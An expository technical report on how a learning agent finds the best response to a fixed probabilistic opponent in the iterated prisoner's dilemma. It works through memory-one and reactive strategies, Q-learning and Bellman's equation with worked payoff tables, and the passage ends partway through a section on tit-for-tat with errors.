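# How a learning agent best responds to a fixed probabilistic opponent in the iterated prisoner's dilemma

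## The repeated game, the fixed opponent and the learner

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Each player scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does, but both score lower when both defect than when both cooperate. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher are usually credited with discovering the game. They had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row at the RAND Corporation in early 1950, and Albert Tucker later added the story about prison sentences, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997).

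The iterated prisoner's dilemma is this game repeated between the same two players. It is a standard model of price setting between rival firms and of the evolution of cooperation. In one version, only one player, the learner, adapts. The opponent follows a fixed rule, under which its chance of cooperating may depend on earlier events. The learner looks for the strategy that earns it the most against that rule. Depending on the opponent's probabilities, the best strategy may be to defect in every round, cooperate in every round, or switch between the two.

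### A single round

T is the temptation payoff for defecting against a cooperator, R is the reward for mutual cooperation, P is the punishment for mutual defection, and S is the "sucker's" payoff for cooperating while the other player defects. Each cell lists the learner's payoff first.

| | Opponent cooperates (C) | Opponent defects (D) |
|---|---|---|
| **Learner cooperates (C)** | R, R = 3, 3 | S, T = 0, 5 |
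| **Learner defects (D)** | T, S = 5, 0 | P, P = 1, 1 |

This report uses the payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0 unless otherwise noted. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, point out that these values are the most common in the literature.

Two inequalities define the game. The ordering T > R > P > S creates the dilemma. The condition 2R > T + S matters only when the game is repeated, where it ensures that players can't do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by always cooperating. With the usual payoffs, taking turns earns each player an average of (5 + 0)/2 = 2.5 per round, while always cooperating earns 3.

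In a single round, knowing the opponent does not help the learner. If the opponent cooperates with probability q, cooperating earns the learner 3q on average, and defecting earns 5q + (1 − q) = 1 + 4q. Defecting therefore earns 1 + q more, which is positive for every q.

### Many rounds

In a repeated game, a move can affect what the opponent does later. If two rational players know which round is the last, both defect in it because nothing follows. Foreseeing this, both also defect in the round before, and so on back to the start. This argument, called backward induction, assumes that the opponent reasons. A fixed opponent does not, so a learner may still gain by cooperating early in a match of known length, though it should defect in the final round. An infinite match has no final round and therefore no end effects.

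An endless stream of positive payoffs has an infinite sum, so comparing two strategies takes some other measure. One is the average payoff per round in the long run, which Wang and Lin (2019), in *Pure Strategy Best Responses to Mixed Strategies in Repeated Games*, write as the limit of

(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_k) / k

as the number of rounds k grows, where r₁ is the payoff in round one, r₂ in round two, and so on. The other is the discounted payoff, which Zhu and Lin (2025), in *Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games*, use:

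r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Round numbers start at zero, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies each payoff once for every round it lies in the future. We can also read γ as the chance that the match continues after each round, so a γ of 0.9 describes a match that lasts ten rounds on average.

Average and discounted payoffs can favour different strategies. Take an opponent that cooperates until the learner first defects, then defects forever. A learner that always cooperates averages 3 a round, and one that always defects averages 1, because the 5 it earns in the first round has no effect on an average over infinitely many rounds. That 5 does count in a discounted total, where permanent cooperation is worth 3/(1 − γ) and permanent defection is worth 5 + γ/(1 − γ). The two totals are equal at γ = ½, and the learner should defect if γ is lower. At γ = 0.9 the totals are 30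 and 14, which multiplying by 1 − γ converts to per-round values of 3 and 1.4. As γ approaches 1, these per-round values approach the averages, so the average describes a very patient learner.

### Strategies with one round of memory

A memory-one strategy consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The opponent's probabilities are q = (q1, q2, q3, q4), following the outcomes CC, CD, DC and DD, with the opponent's own move written first. So q2 is its chance of cooperating after it cooperated and the learner defected. Wang and Lin give the example q = (0.9, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1). This opponent nearly always cooperates after mutual cooperation, does so half the time after only the learner defected, and seldom cooperates after defecting itself.

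To turn the four numbers into moves, the opponent draws a random number between 0 and 1 each round and cooperates if it is below the relevant probability. Suppose both players cooperated in round 1.

| Round | Previous outcome (opponent first) | Chance of cooperating | Draw | Opponent | Learner | Payoffs (learner, opponent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | CC | q1 = 0.9 | 0.34 | C | D | 5, 0 |
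| 3 | CD | q2 = 0.5 | 0.71 | D | C | 0, 5 |
| 4 | DC | q3 = 0.2 | 0.55 | D | D | 1, 1 |
| 5 | DD | q4 = 0.1 | 0.06 | C | C | 3, 3 |

The learner may also have a memory-one strategy, p = (p1, p2, p3, p4). Each player writes its own move first, so the round that the opponent records as CD is DC for the learner. After round 2 above, for example, the opponent uses q2 and the learner uses p3. Only CC and DD are the same for both players. Mixing up the order swaps the middle two entries, which can produce a very different strategy. Tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, is (1, 0, 1, 0). With the middle entries swapped, it becomes (1, 1, 0, 0), which repeats its own last move forever and ignores the other player.

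Tit-for-tat also belongs to the simpler family of reactive strategies, which depend only on the other player's last move. A reactive strategy is defined by two numbers, the probability y of cooperating after the other player cooperates and the probability z of cooperating after the other player defects. Written as a memory-one strategy, it is (y, z, y, z). *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues, 2024) uses the shorter notation (y, z), in which tit-for-tat is (1, 0) and always defect is (0, 0). A memory-one strategy is deterministic if all four of its entries are 0 or 1, so there are 2⁴ = 16 deterministic memory-one strategies.

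None of this specifies the opening move. The opening move rarely affects the average payoff, and it never does against an opponent whose four probabilities all lie strictly between 0 and 1, provided the learner does not repeat its own first move forever. Such an opponent eventually makes every move in every situation, so the effect of the start fades. Tit-for-tat never acts by chance, so the opening move can have a permanent effect. For example, two tit-for-tat players who open with different moves alternate between cooperating and defecting forever.

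### Two meanings of "mixed strategy"

An opponent can randomise in two ways, and researchers have used the word "mixed" for both. The opponent in the table makes a new random choice every round, which Wang and Lin call a mixed strategy. Zhu and Lin call this a behavioural strategy and use "mixed" for an opponent that randomly picks one strategy before the match and keeps it until the end.

Whether the opponent randomizes every round or only once affects what the learner can earn. Suppose the opponent tosses a fair coin to choose between always defect and tit-for-tat, which opens with cooperation. If it tosses the coin every round, it cooperates half the time after the learner cooperates and never after the learner defects, which makes it the reactive strategy (0.5, 0). No learner can average more than 1.5 per round against it. If it tosses the coin only once, before the match, its past moves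 give the learner information about which strategy it is playing. A learner that opens with cooperation and then copies the opponent's last move averages 3 per round in half of all matches and 1 in the other half, or 2 overall.

By Kuhn's theorem, which the handbook chapter *Repeated Games with Complete Information* applies to repeated games, players with perfect recall lose nothing by restricting themselves to behavioural strategies. However, the behavioural strategy that matches a draw made before the match may need a much longer memory than any of the strategies in the draw. In the coin example, it would cooperate in round one with probability ½, then play tit-for-tat if it had cooperated and always defect if it had not. It would have to remember that choice however long the match lasted, because both strategies defect during a long run of defections by the learner, and the last few rounds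 would not show which one to continue.

Until the section on opponents drawn at random from several, "random" and "probabilistic" refer to fresh randomising in each round.

### Why a fixed opponent leaves a one-player problem

A memory-one opponent chooses its next move with probabilities that depend only on the last round. The learner can therefore treat the match as a Markov decision process, a one-player decision problem in which the current state and the player's action determine the probabilities of the next state and the reward. The state is the outcome of the last round, and the action is the learner's next move. Given that move, the opponent's probabilities determine how likely each next state is. Zhu and Lin describe the other players in this construction as "stationary noise".

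For q = (0.9, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1) the problem looks like this, with the opponent's move first in each state:

| State | Expected payoff now from C | Expected payoff now from D | Opponent's chance of cooperating one round later, after C | The same, after D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 2.7 | 4.6 | 0.83 | 0.46 |
| CD | 1.5 | 3.0 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| DC | 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| DD | 0.3 | 1.4 | 0.27 | 0.14 |

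In the top row, the opponent cooperates with probability 0.9 after CC. If the learner cooperates, the next state is CC with probability 0.9 and DC with probability 0.1, so a round later the opponent cooperates with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83. If the learner defects, the next state is CD or DD, and that probability is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.46.

Defection gives the learner a higher immediate payoff in every row, just as in the single round. Cooperating can be worthwhile only because it makes the opponent more likely to cooperate afterwards, as the last two columns show. If those columns were equal, as they are for an opponent with the same chance of cooperating after every outcome, the learner should always defect.

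All this depends on the opponent's rule staying fixed. *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (Meylahn and Schäfer, 2026) studies two players who both learn. At any moment each player faces a stationary environment with a best response, but that environment changes whenever the other player's strategy does.

### Learning without knowing the probabilities

A learner that knew q could calculate its best response. Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, does without that knowledge. The learner keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a), each standing for the long-term discounted payoff of taking action a in state s and choosing as well as possible afterwards. Four states and two moves make eight entries. After each round the learner corrects one of them:

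Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the payoff just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is over the two moves a′ available in that state. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves towards the new evidence.

Suppose α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, and the learner defects in state CC while the opponent cooperates, so r = 5 and the new state is CD. The learner's old estimate for defecting after CC is 20, and its estimates in state CD are 18 for cooperating and 17 for defecting. Adding the payoff to the discounted higher estimate in CD gives 5 + 0.9 × 18 = 21.2, which is 1.2 above the old estimate. The learner moves its estimate a tenth of the way, to 20.12. Meylahn and Schäfer multiply r by 1 − γ before the update, which divides every payoff and estimate in this example by ten and puts the estimates on the scale of a single round's payoff.

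Each update changes only the estimate for the move the learner made, so a learner that always picks the move with the higher estimate may never discover that the other one is better. To avoid this, the learner can explore. Under the ε-greedy rule, it picks the move with the higher estimate with probability 1 − ε, and picks one of the two moves at random with probability ε. If ε = 0.1 and the estimates after CC are 20.12 for defecting and 19 for cooperating, the learner defects with probability 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95 and cooperates with probability 0.05. If it keeps trying both moves in every state and lowers α at a suitable rate, its estimates converge on the true values. However, a learner with a constant ε keeps making some moves that it estimates to be worse, so it earns less than its best response would.

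### What to ask about each opponent

A best response for the learner is a strategy that earns at least as much against the opponent as every other strategy, including those that remember the entire match. Wang and Lin prove that a deterministic best response always exists against a memory-one opponent whose probabilities all lie strictly between 0 and 1.

The payoff pair gives the two players' long-run average payoffs, with the learner's first. When the learner plays its best response, the pair is (5, 0) against always cooperate and (3, 3) against tit-for-tat. The learner tries to maximize only its own payoff, so its best response may leave the opponent with less than the learner, the same, or more.

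Always defecting requires no memory, but the learner's other best responses depend on the last round. Press and Dyson show that a player gains nothing by remembering more rounds than the other player does, so remembering one round is enough against any memory-one opponent. This result doesn't hold when the opponent is chosen at random before the match. Zhu and Lin prove that in this case there may be no fixed length of memory that is enough.

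## How the best response to a fixed opponent is computed

A learner that knows a memory-one opponent's four probabilities can find its best response by computing the payoff of each of eleven deterministic replies and choosing the reply with the highest. The main example here is the opponent q = (0.9, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1). Payoffs are long-run averages except where a discount factor appears.

### From probabilities to average payoffs

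The opponent's move comes first in each state, so the opponent uses q2 and the learner uses p3 in state CD, while the opponent uses q3 and the learner uses p2 in state DC. The players choose independently, so the probability of each next state is the product of the probabilities of their two moves.

| From | to CC | to CD | to DC | to DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 0.9 p1 | 0.9 (1 − p1) | 0.1 p1 | 0.1 (1 − p1) |
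| CD | 0.5 p3 | 0.5 (1 − p3) | 0.5 p3 | 0.5 (1 − p3) |
| DC | 0.2 p2 | 0.2 (1 − p2) | 0.8 p2 | 0.8 (1 − p2) |
| DD | 0.1 p4 | 0.1 (1 − p4) | 0.9 p4 | 0.9 (1 − p4) |

The current state alone fixes the chances of the next one, which makes the match a Markov chain. Over a long match each state settles to a fixed share of the rounds, and the match enters each state as often as it leaves it. Suppose the learner plays tit-for-tat, p = (1, 0, 1, 0). Writing f for the shares, the table gives

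f(CC) = 0.9 f(CC) + 0.5 f(CD)

f(CD) = 0.2 f(DC) + 0.1 f(DD)

f(DC) = 0.1 f(CC) + 0.5 f(CD)

f(DD) = 0.8 f(DC) + 0.9 f(DD)

The first equation makes CC five times as common as CD. The third then makes DC as common as CD, and the fourth makes DD eight times as common as DC. The shares of CC, CD, DC and DD are therefore 5/15, 1/15, 1/15 and 8/15. The learner averages (5 × 3 + 1 × 5 + 1 × 0 + 8 × 1)/15 = 28/15, or about 1.87, and the opponent earns the same.

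A learner that always cooperates only ever sees CC and DC. The match moves from CC to DC with probability 0.1 and back with probability 0.2, so CC takes up two thirds of the rounds. The learner earns 2/3 × 3 = 2, and the opponent earns 2/3 × 3 + 1/3 × 5 = 3.67. Against a learner that always defects, the match moves between CD and DD, with shares of 1/6 and 5/6, and the payoff pair is (1.67, 0.83). The same reasoning gives a formula for the learner's payoff in each case:

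Always cooperate: [R q3 + S (1 − q1)] / (1 − q1 + q3)

Always defect: [T q4 + P (1 − q2)] / (1 − q2 + q4)

### Sixteen replies, eleven payoffs

Five of the sixteen deterministic replies can be dropped because they end up as always cooperate or always defect. The reply (1, 1, 0, 0), which *Controlling conditional expectations by zero-determinant strategies* (2020) labels "Repeat", repeats its opening move forever. The replies (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0) end up as always defect, because they never return to cooperation after a defection and a randomising opponent sooner or later produces the outcome that makes them defect. Similarly, (1, 1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 1) end up as always cooperate. Wang and Lin found these equivalences by comparing the payoff formulas, which leaves eleven distinct formulas.

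Here are the eleven replies to the example opponent, from best to worst for the learner. Figures are rounded.

| Reply p | When the learner cooperates | CC | CD | DC | DD | Learner | Opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | Always | 0.67 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 2.00 | 3.67 |
| (1, 0, 1, 1) | Unless it was the only one to cooperate | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 1.89 | 2.95 |
| (1, 0, 1, 0) | After the opponent cooperates (tit-for-tat) | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.53 | 1.87 | 1.87 |
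| (1, 0, 0, 1) | After two equal moves (win-stay lose-shift) | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 1.76 | 2.65 |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) | Only after it alone defected | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.69 | 1.69 | 1.31 |
| (0, 0, 0, 0) | Never | 0 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.83 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| (0, 1, 1, 0) | After two different moves | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 1.64 | 3.00 |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) | Every other round | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 1.63 | 2.56 |
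| (0, 1, 1, 1) | Unless both cooperated | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.02 | 1.62 | 3.53 |
| (0, 0, 0, 1) | Only after both defected | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 1.57 | 2.28 |
| (0, 1, 0, 1) | After the opponent defects | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.12 | 1.57 | 3.19 |

*Controlling conditional expectations by zero-determinant strategies* also lists an equation that the shares must satisfy for each deterministic strategy, which helps check the arithmetic. A tit-for-tat player is the only cooperator exactly as often as it is the only defector, so CD and DC must be equal in its row. For win-stay lose-shift, DC and DD must be equal. The computed shares satisfy both conditions.

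Always cooperating is the best response, and it also gives the opponent a higher payoff than any other reply does. Per round, always defecting earns the learner a third of a point less than always cooperating, but leaves it 0.83 points ahead of the opponent instead of 1.67 behind. A learner trying to beat its opponent would therefore choose differently from one trying to maximise its own payoff.

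The ranking depends on the payoffs as well as on q. If P rises from 1 to 1.5, always defecting earns (5 × 0.1 + 1.5 × 0.5)/0.6 = 2.08, while always cooperating still earns 2.

### Why some deterministic reply is always best

The table leaves out every reply that randomises. To see why none of them can do better, take the second-best reply, (1, 0, 1, 1), and let p2 vary while the other three probabilities stay put. Solving the balance equations gives a payoff of

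(7.2 − 1.2 p2) / (3.8 − 0.8 p2)

which rises from 1.89 at p2 = 0 to 2 at p2 = 1. Its slope is 1.2 divided by the square of the denominator, so it is positive for every p2. No intermediate value beats both ends.

Wang and Lin prove that, in general, the learner's payoff never switches between rising and falling as one probability moves from 0 to 1 and the others stay fixed. The reason is easiest to see in a formula from *Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies* (Glynatsi and Knight, 2019), which expresses the payoff as one quadratic expression in p1 to p4 divided by another. Neither quadratic contains a square such as p1², so with three probabilities fixed, the numerator and denominator are both linear functions of the fourth. The slope of such a ratio always has the same sign, provided the denominator is never zero. Wang and Lin checked this with Z3, a program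 that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold at once.

Some best response is therefore deterministic. The learner can start from any reply and move p1 to 0 or 1, choosing an end that does not lower the payoff, then do the same for p2, p3 and p4. The result is deterministic and earns at least as much as the starting reply. The only step that needs changing is one that would lead to Repeat, where the denominator is zero. The payoff is constant along such a step, so the learner can move to the other end instead.

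A randomised reply can still do as well as the best deterministic one. Glynatsi and Knight note that against an unconditional cooperator, (½, 0, 0, 0) does as well as always defecting, and some opponents, called equalisers, give every reply the same payoff.

No table is needed for one class of opponents. Wang and Lin prove that always defecting is best whenever q3 ≤ q1 ≤ q4 ≤ q2. This order ranks the outcomes from the opponent's best payoff to its worst, so the opponent cooperates less when its payoff in the previous round was higher.

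Wang and Lin also conclude that there are no local maxima, so a learner that keeps adjusting its probabilities to earn more must end at the best response. This does not follow from their theorem, and it is false. Take q = (0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), an opponent that cooperates readily only after mutual cooperation. Always defecting earns 1.4 and always cooperating earns 1.5. A learner that cooperates in a share c of all rounds earns

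1.4 − c [1 − 0.22 / (1 − 0.8 p1)]

and the bracket is positive unless p1 is above 0.975. Near always defect, a little more cooperation therefore costs the learner, because mutual cooperation is rare and the learner abandons it as soon as it occurs. A learner that moves only in small, profitable steps stays where it is. Glynatsi and Knight likewise expect several local optima, and they give a test for whether defection is stable, based on the slope of the payoff at p = (0, 0, 0, 0). Always defect passes that test here even though it is not the best response.

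### Opponents that sometimes act with certainty

The list of eleven and the formulas assume that q1 to q4 are all strictly between 0 and 1. If any of them is exactly 0 or 1, the match can get trapped in some of the states, and the opening moves may affect which ones.

The opponent (1, 0, 0, 0), which cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever, does not satisfy the condition. If both players open with cooperation, the reply (1, 0, 0, 0) averages 3 against it and always defect averages 1, although the two replies tie against any opponent that satisfies the condition. A small change in the learner's strategy can also change its payoff abruptly. A learner that cooperates after CC with probability 0.999, and defects after everything else, eventually defects once and averages 1 over an endless match. Raising that probability to exactly 1 brings the average to 3. If the opponent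 opens with defection, no reply averages more than 1. The learner therefore has to compare all sixteen replies separately for each opening.

A deterministic best response still exists. Zhu and Lin prove this for discounted payoffs, whatever the opponent's probabilities. *Symmetric solution of the Bellman optimality equation for repeated harmony game* (2026) derives such responses to deterministic opponents, including win-stay lose-shift, in the harmony game, where cooperating is the better move even in a single round.

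### Why a longer memory earns nothing more

So far the learner has remembered only one round. Suppose it instead repeats the cycle C, C, D, D, which takes two rounds of memory because its last move alone doesn't determine its next one. If the example opponent's chance of cooperating is x, its chance one round later is 0.2 + 0.7x when the learner cooperates and 0.1 + 0.4x when it defects. Over the four rounds of the cycle, the opponent's chance settles into a repeating pattern of 0.21, 0.35, 0.44 and 0.28, and the learner's average payoff is 1.64 per round.

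A memory-one learner can earn the same payoff as the cycle. Mutual cooperation occurs with probability 0.21 in the first round of the cycle, after which the learner cooperates, and with probability 0.35 in the second, after which it defects. The learner therefore cooperates after mutual cooperation 0.21/(0.21 + 0.35) = 38% of the time. Repeating this calculation for the other outcomes gives p = (0.38, 0.55, 0.38, 0.56). A learner that uses these probabilities produces the same shares of CC, CD, DC and DD as the cycle, so each player earns the same payoff as under the cycle.

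Press and Dyson prove that this replacement always works. The opponent's next move depends only on the last outcome. The chance of any pair of moves after that outcome is therefore the opponent's probability times the learner's, and averaging the learner's probability over all older histories leaves this product unchanged. The best memory-one reply is thus at least as good as any reply with a longer memory. Together with Wang and Lin's theorem, this means the best of the eleven replies is a best response among all strategies.

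With discounted payoffs, the timing of each round matters, so the averaging has to happen separately for every round. The resulting strategy may look back only one round but change as the match goes on. Zhu and Lin solve this problem by treating the match as a Markov decision process whose states are the remembered rounds. Such a process always has an optimal rule that is deterministic and does not change over time. They prove that against an opponent that remembers any fixed number of rounds K, a deterministic strategy that also remembers K rounds is enough for a best response. Against several opponents at once, the learner needs as much memory as the opponent that remembers most.

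Listing every reply soon becomes impractical, however. A memory of K rounds gives 4^K states and 2^(4^K) deterministic replies, which is 16 replies for one round, 65,536 for two and about 18 billion billion for three. For longer memories, Wang and Lin instead solve the decision process by linear programming.

These results describe a reply's payoff against a known opponent. A learner that does not know q can still estimate it from older rounds.

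### The region of attainable payoffs

Each reply can be plotted as a point, with the learner's payoff on the horizontal axis and the opponent's on the vertical axis. McAvoy and Nowak (2019), in *Reactive Learning Strategies for Iterated Games*, prove that changing one of the learner's probabilities moves this point along a straight line. In the earlier example, raising p2 from 0 to 1 moves it from (1.89, 2.95) to (2, 3.67). At p2 = ½ it reaches (1.94, 3.26), slightly less than halfway, so equal changes in the probability do not move the point equal distances.

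From this they conclude that all attainable payoff pairs form the convex hull of the eleven deterministic points, the shape enclosed by a rubber band stretched around them. A learner can reach the points in between by playing one deterministic reply for a long block of rounds and then another. If the blocks keep growing, the rounds right after each switch have no effect on the long-run average, and the relative lengths of the blocks determine where the average payoff pair falls between the two points.

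For q = (0.9, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1), the eleven points in the table give a region with six corners:

| Corner | Learner | Opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate (1, 1, 1, 1) | 2.00 | 3.67 |
| Tit-for-tat (1, 0, 1, 0) | 1.87 | 1.87 |
| Always defect (0, 0, 0, 0) | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| (0, 0, 0, 1) | 1.57 | 2.28 |
| (0, 1, 0, 1) | 1.57 | 3.19 |
| (0, 1, 1, 1) | 1.62 | 3.53 |

The other five points lie inside. McAvoy and Nowak's example, an opponent with probabilities (0.7881, 0.8888, 0.4686, 0.0792), also has six corners. For each of the eleven points, they give a game and an opponent for which that point is a corner, so none of the points is redundant in general. None of those games is a prisoner's dilemma, so the examples do not rule out a shorter list for the prisoner's dilemma.

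The best response gives the point farthest to the right in the region, where the learner's payoff is highest. The region is much taller than it is wide because the learner's choice of reply changes its own payoff by at most 0.43 but the opponent's by as much as 2.83. If the opponent plays an equaliser strategy, the region narrows to a vertical line, and every reply gives the learner the same payoff.

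### Solving the problem with discounting

With a discount factor, the learner can use Bellman's optimality equation, which defines the value V(s) of a state as the most the learner can expect to earn from there on:

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ Pr(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

Here r(s, a) is the expected payoff from making move a now, and the sum runs over the possible next states s′, each weighted by its probability. In each state, the best response makes the move that attains the maximum. To solve the equation, the learner can start with any guesses for the four values, put them into the right-hand side, and repeat with the resulting values. Zhu and Lin show that each repetition multiplies the largest error by at most γ. At γ = 0.9, fifty repetitions shrink it to about a two-hundredth of its original size.

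For the example opponent at γ = 0.9, the solution is:

| State | Value of cooperating now | Value of defecting now | Best move |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 22.33 | 21.69 | C |
| CD | 19.26 | 19.09 | C |
| DC | 16.96 | 17.14 | D |
| DD | 16.19 | 16.49 | D |

The best response is now tit-for-tat. Cooperating after the opponent has defected would still make the opponent more cooperative later, but at this discount factor the later gain is worth less than the immediate loss.

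Another method is to start with any strategy, calculate what each state is worth under it, switch to a better move wherever there is one, and repeat until nothing changes. Reinforcement learning researchers call the switching step policy improvement. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) equates this step with the best response of game theory, although reaching a best response can take several steps. If the agent maximizes its average payoff against the example opponent and starts with always defect, the first step changes its strategy to tit-for-tat, the second changes it to always cooperate, and the third leaves it unchanged.

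Policy improvement also escapes the local maximum described above, because it can change the reply in states that the current strategy never reaches. Against (0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), the first step away from always defect changes only the reply to mutual cooperation. The average payoff stays at 1.4, since mutual cooperation never occurs. But the change makes mutual cooperation worth reaching, so the second step switches to cooperating in every state.

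### A test for always cooperating

Bellman's equation also gives a test for when always cooperating is a best response, without comparing all the replies. The following derivation is original to this reference.

Let x be the opponent's current chance of cooperating, and let V(x) be the discounted total for a learner that cooperates now and forever:

V(x) = xR + (1 − x)S + γ [x V(q1) + (1 − x) V(q3)]

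This is a straight line in x. Its slope k satisfies k = (R − S) + γk(q1 − q3), so

k = (R − S) / [1 − γ(q1 − q3)]

The slope measures how much the opponent's willingness to cooperate is worth: a chance that is 0.1 higher adds 0.1k to the learner's total. Now suppose the learner defects once and then goes back to cooperating. The next round's chance of cooperation becomes q2 instead of q1 if the opponent cooperates this round, and q4 instead of q3 if it defects. The single defection does not pay if

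x(T − R) + (1 − x)(P − S) ≤ γk [x(q1 − q2) + (1 − x)(q3 − q4)]

The left side is the learner's immediate gain from defecting, and the right side is its later loss, which is the expected drop in the opponent's chance of cooperating next round, multiplied by k and discounted by one round. If the inequality holds for x equal to each of q1, q2, q3 and q4, then always cooperating solves Bellman's equation and is a best response. Both sides are linear in x, so checking the largest and smallest of the four is enough.

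For average payoffs, set γ = 1, which works unless q1 = 1 and q3 = 0. The example opponent then has k = 3/(1 − 0.7) = 10, and the test becomes

1 + x ≤ 1 + 3x

which holds for every x. At x = 0.9, defecting gains 1.9 now and costs 3.7 later, while at x = 0.1 it gains 1.1 and costs 1.3. If q2 were 0.7 instead of 0.5, the right side would be 1 + x as well, and defecting would neither gain nor lose anything. That opponent is an equaliser.

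With discounting, x = 0.1 is the hardest case for the example opponent, and the test holds only if γ is at least 0.948. A similar test for always defecting replaces k with (T − P)/[1 − γ(q2 − q4)] and reverses the inequality. Always defecting is best for γ up to 0.848. Between these two limits, the best response cooperates in some states and defects in others, as tit-for-tat does at γ = 0.9.

Always cooperating can fail the test and still earn the highest average, because the test may fail only in a state that an unconditional cooperator never reaches. Against q = (0.99, 0.01, 0.5, 0.45), the test fails only at x = 0.01, which arises after the learner alone has defected. In that state the learner would do better to defect again, but a learner that always cooperates never reaches it and earns an average of 2.94, the highest possible.

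## An opponent that reacts only to the learner's last move

A reactive opponent (y, z) cooperates with probability y after the learner cooperates and with probability z after the learner defects. A tit-for-tat player that errs in a fraction e of rounds is (1 − e, e). Generous tit-for-tat, which deliberately forgives a fraction z of defections, is (1, z). An opponent with y = z ignores the learner's moves and cooperates with a fixed probability.

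Against these opponents, the learner needs to consider only three of the eleven replies from the previous section: always cooperate, always defect, and alternate between cooperating and defecting. Alternating ranked eighth of the eleven against (0.9, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1), but it is the best reply to some reactive opponents.

### Why only three replies matter

The opponent's chance of cooperating depends only on the learner's last move, so the learner's expected payoff in each round after the first depends only on its moves in that round and the one before.

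| Learner's last move | Learner's move now | Opponent's chance of cooperating | Learner's expected payoff now |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | C | y | 3y |
| C | D | y | 1 + 4y |
| D | C | z | 3z |
| D | D | z | 1 + 4z |

Over a long match, the learner switches from cooperation to defection as often as it switches back, give or take one. It earns (1 + 4y) + 3z from each pair of switches, the same as from two rounds of alternating. In every other round it repeats its last move and earns what always cooperating or always defecting would earn. Its average payoff is a weighted average of the payoffs of the three replies, so it can't be higher than the best of them. For example, the cycle C, C, D, D puts half the weight on alternating and a quarter on each of the other two.

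The same argument covers replies that randomise or remember the whole match, because the opponent's draw in each round depends only on the learner's last move. Glynatsi and colleagues prove a more general version, for opponents that react to any fixed number of the learner's past moves. They show that the learner can replace any reply with one that depends only on the learner's own past moves, without changing either player's payoff, and that some deterministic reply of this kind is a best response. With one round of memory, the four such replies are the three above and Repeat.

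These are the payoffs, with two example opponents:

| Reply | Learner's average | Opponent's average | Payoff pair against (0.9, 0.1) | Payoff pair against (0.9, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3y | 5 − 2y | (2.7, 3.2) | (2.7, 3.2) |
| Alternate | (1 + 3z + 4y)/2 | (6 − y − 2z)/2 | (2.45, 2.45) | (2.9, 2.15) |
| Always defect | 1 + 4z | 1 − z | (1.4, 0.9) | (2.6, 0.6) |

The formulas also hold when y or z is exactly 0 or 1. A match against a reactive opponent can't get trapped as it can against (1, 0, 0, 0), because one cooperative move returns the opponent's chance of cooperating to y, however often the learner has defected.

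### Where each reply is best

Comparing the three formulas gives two conditions:

Always cooperating is best when 2y − 3z ≥ 1.

Always defecting is best when 4y − 5z ≤ 1.

Alternating cooperation and defection is the best reply in the region between the two boundaries. On each boundary, the best replies from the two neighboring regions earn the same payoff. The coin-tossing opponent (0.5, 0) lies on the first boundary, so always cooperating and alternating both earn 1.5 per round against it.

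The opponent (0.9, 0.1) satisfies the first condition, as 1.8 − 0.3 = 1.5, so the learner should always cooperate. The payoff pair is then (2.7, 3.2). The opponent (0.9, 0.4) satisfies neither condition, as 1.8 − 1.2 = 0.6 and 3.6 − 2 = 1.6, so the learner should alternate. The payoff pair is then (2.9, 2.15). Both opponents respond to cooperation in the same way. The second is more lenient towards defection, so the learner no longer needs to cooperate in every round, and the opponent gets 2.15 instead of 3.2.

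If y and z are each drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, always defecting is the best response to 77.5% of reactive opponents, alternating is best against 14.2%, and always cooperating is best against 8.3%.

Alternating works because defection is worth more at some times than at others. It gains the learner T − R = 2 when the opponent cooperates, but only P − S = 1 when the opponent defects. An alternating learner always defects just after it has cooperated, when a reactive opponent with y > z is most likely to cooperate. For any payoffs, alternating beats the average of the other two replies by

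½ (y − z) [(T − R) − (P − S)]

which is (y − z)/2 here. Against (0.9, 0.4), the other two replies average 2.65, and alternating earns 0.25 more.

The difference y − z appears in most of the results below. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, call it the degree of reciprocity. It is 1 for exact tit-for-tat and 0 for any strategy that ignores the other player, such as always cooperate or always defect.

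### Tit-for-tat with errors

Against a tit-for-tat player with error rate e, the learner should always cooperate if e ≤ 1/5, always defect if e ≥ 1/3, and alternate between cooperating and defecting if e is between those values.

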